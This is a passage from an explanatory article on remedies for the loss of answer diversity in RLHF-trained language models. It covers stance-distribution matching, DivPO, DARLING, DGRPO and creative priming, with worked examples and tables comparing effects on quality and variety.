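where $q$ is the chosen mix, $p_\pi$ is the mix that the policy produces, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. For a single prompt, the best mix lies between the one that ordinary RLHF would give and the target:

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\;q(s)^{\,\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

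The same calculation works for styles. The original example gave lists a half-point bonus and did not reward correctness. Adding a target of half lists and half prose, with γ = 0.5, reduces the share of lists from 94% to 61% at β = 0.1 and from 99.96% to 67% at β = 0.05. That share never passes 73%, however small β becomes.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the new penalty changes only how often each view appears. Answers that express the same view keep the proportions that RLHF would give them. This protects the rest of the training, but the answers in favour of flexibility could still be nearly identical to one another.

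Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the disagreement and another to rate the view in each answer. Measuring the mix of views for every prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings across prompts. A model could meet a half-and-half target by always recommending a plan for Rome and flexibility for Paris. Answers would vary more across prompts, but someone who asked about Rome repeatedly would still get the same recommendation.

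In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers rewarded one side of one disagreement and set a target mix for another. In both settings they tried, the model favoured the rewarded side and moved closer to the target on the other disagreement, so training for one value didn't force the model to narrow on another. The researchers leave for future work whether the method also preserves steerability.

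### Paying for variety

Developers can also reward variety. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects training pairs that favour rare answers while retaining quality. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method from Li and colleagues in the same year, samples several answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to sort them by meaning. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

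Suppose five of eight answers compare time to a river, two compare it to a weaver and one compares it to a thief. Each river answer differs from three of the other seven, so its quality score is multiplied by 3/7. The thief answer differs from all seven, so it keeps its full quality score. If its quality is 0.5, its reward is 0.5, while a river answer with a quality of 0.9 gets a reward of only 0.39. Multiplying quality by difference keeps worthless answers from getting a high reward just for being unusual, but an average answer can still score higher than an excellent one.

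Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, tested DARLING on Qwen3-8B, along with DGRPO, a similar method that measures diversity by the distance between the vectors representing the answers. They drew 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and a larger Qwen model judged quality. DARLING raised quality from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100, but diversity didn't rise (11.7, against 12.3 before training). DGRPO raised diversity to 26.0 but lowered quality to 87.5.

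They then repeated the training with an extra reward for deviation, meaning difference from the original model's answers. The table includes their own method, creative priming, which trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt and leaves the answering model unchanged:

| Training, with the deviation reward | Diversity | Judged quality | Average length | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
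| None (original model) | 12.3 | 90.5 | 261 tokens | 43% |
| DARLING | 18.0 | 88.4 | 410 tokens | 86% |
| DGRPO | 34.0 | 77.3 | 23 tokens | 0.5% |
| Creative priming | 33.4 | 85.7 | 141 tokens | 8% |

After training with DARLING, the model's answers became more than 50% longer and used lists twice as often. Its use of common words such as "the" and "of" also changed more than it did with the other methods. Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of the model's deviation was a change of style rather than content. When asked to name one UFC fighter, for example, it gave a name followed by bold text and a bulleted analysis.

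The original model used lists in a little under half of its answers. It used them almost always after training with DARLING and almost never after training with DGRPO. Both methods therefore made the format more uniform, even though diversity scores rose. A reward for variety can produce a new dominant style, much as the length penalty produced new overconfidence. The longer answers may also be due to the reward model that scored quality, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the diversity and deviation rewards.

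Training harder for variety didn't solve the problem. When Albalak and colleagues increased DGRPO's group size from 8 to 64, the trained model's answers moved further from the original model's, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 33 to 25.

Creative priming did better, which suggests that some of the loss came from retraining the answering model. The trained hint-writer also worked with models not used in its training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers among 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and judged quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Like verbalised sampling, this shows that a model can be more varied without writing worse, but not that anyone has repaired the training that made it repetitive.

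### Remedies tested on both variety and accuracy

A convincing trial has to measure both what the model can still get right and how varied its answers are. Most of these trials measured only one of the two:

| Remedy | Accuracy or quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Edited neurons, Shinoda and colleagues | Small, mixed changes on TruthfulQA | Not measured |
| Length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues | TriviaQA accuracy fell, MMLU didn't change | Not reported |
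| MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues | Quality held or improved, including on tasks with verifiable rewards | Improved |
| Stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues | Favoured the rewarded side, no accuracy result | Mix of views moved closer to the target |
| DARLING and DGRPO with deviation, Albalak and colleagues | Judged quality fell | Improved in content, narrowed in format |

MARA has the best results on both, but it mainly targets the imbalance inherited from the reference model, which can exist without a style bias in the reward. Chen and colleagues tested the reward more directly in their image experiments by changing it and measuring both accuracy and variety. No trial in the table corrected a style bias in a language model's reward and measured both of these outcomes.
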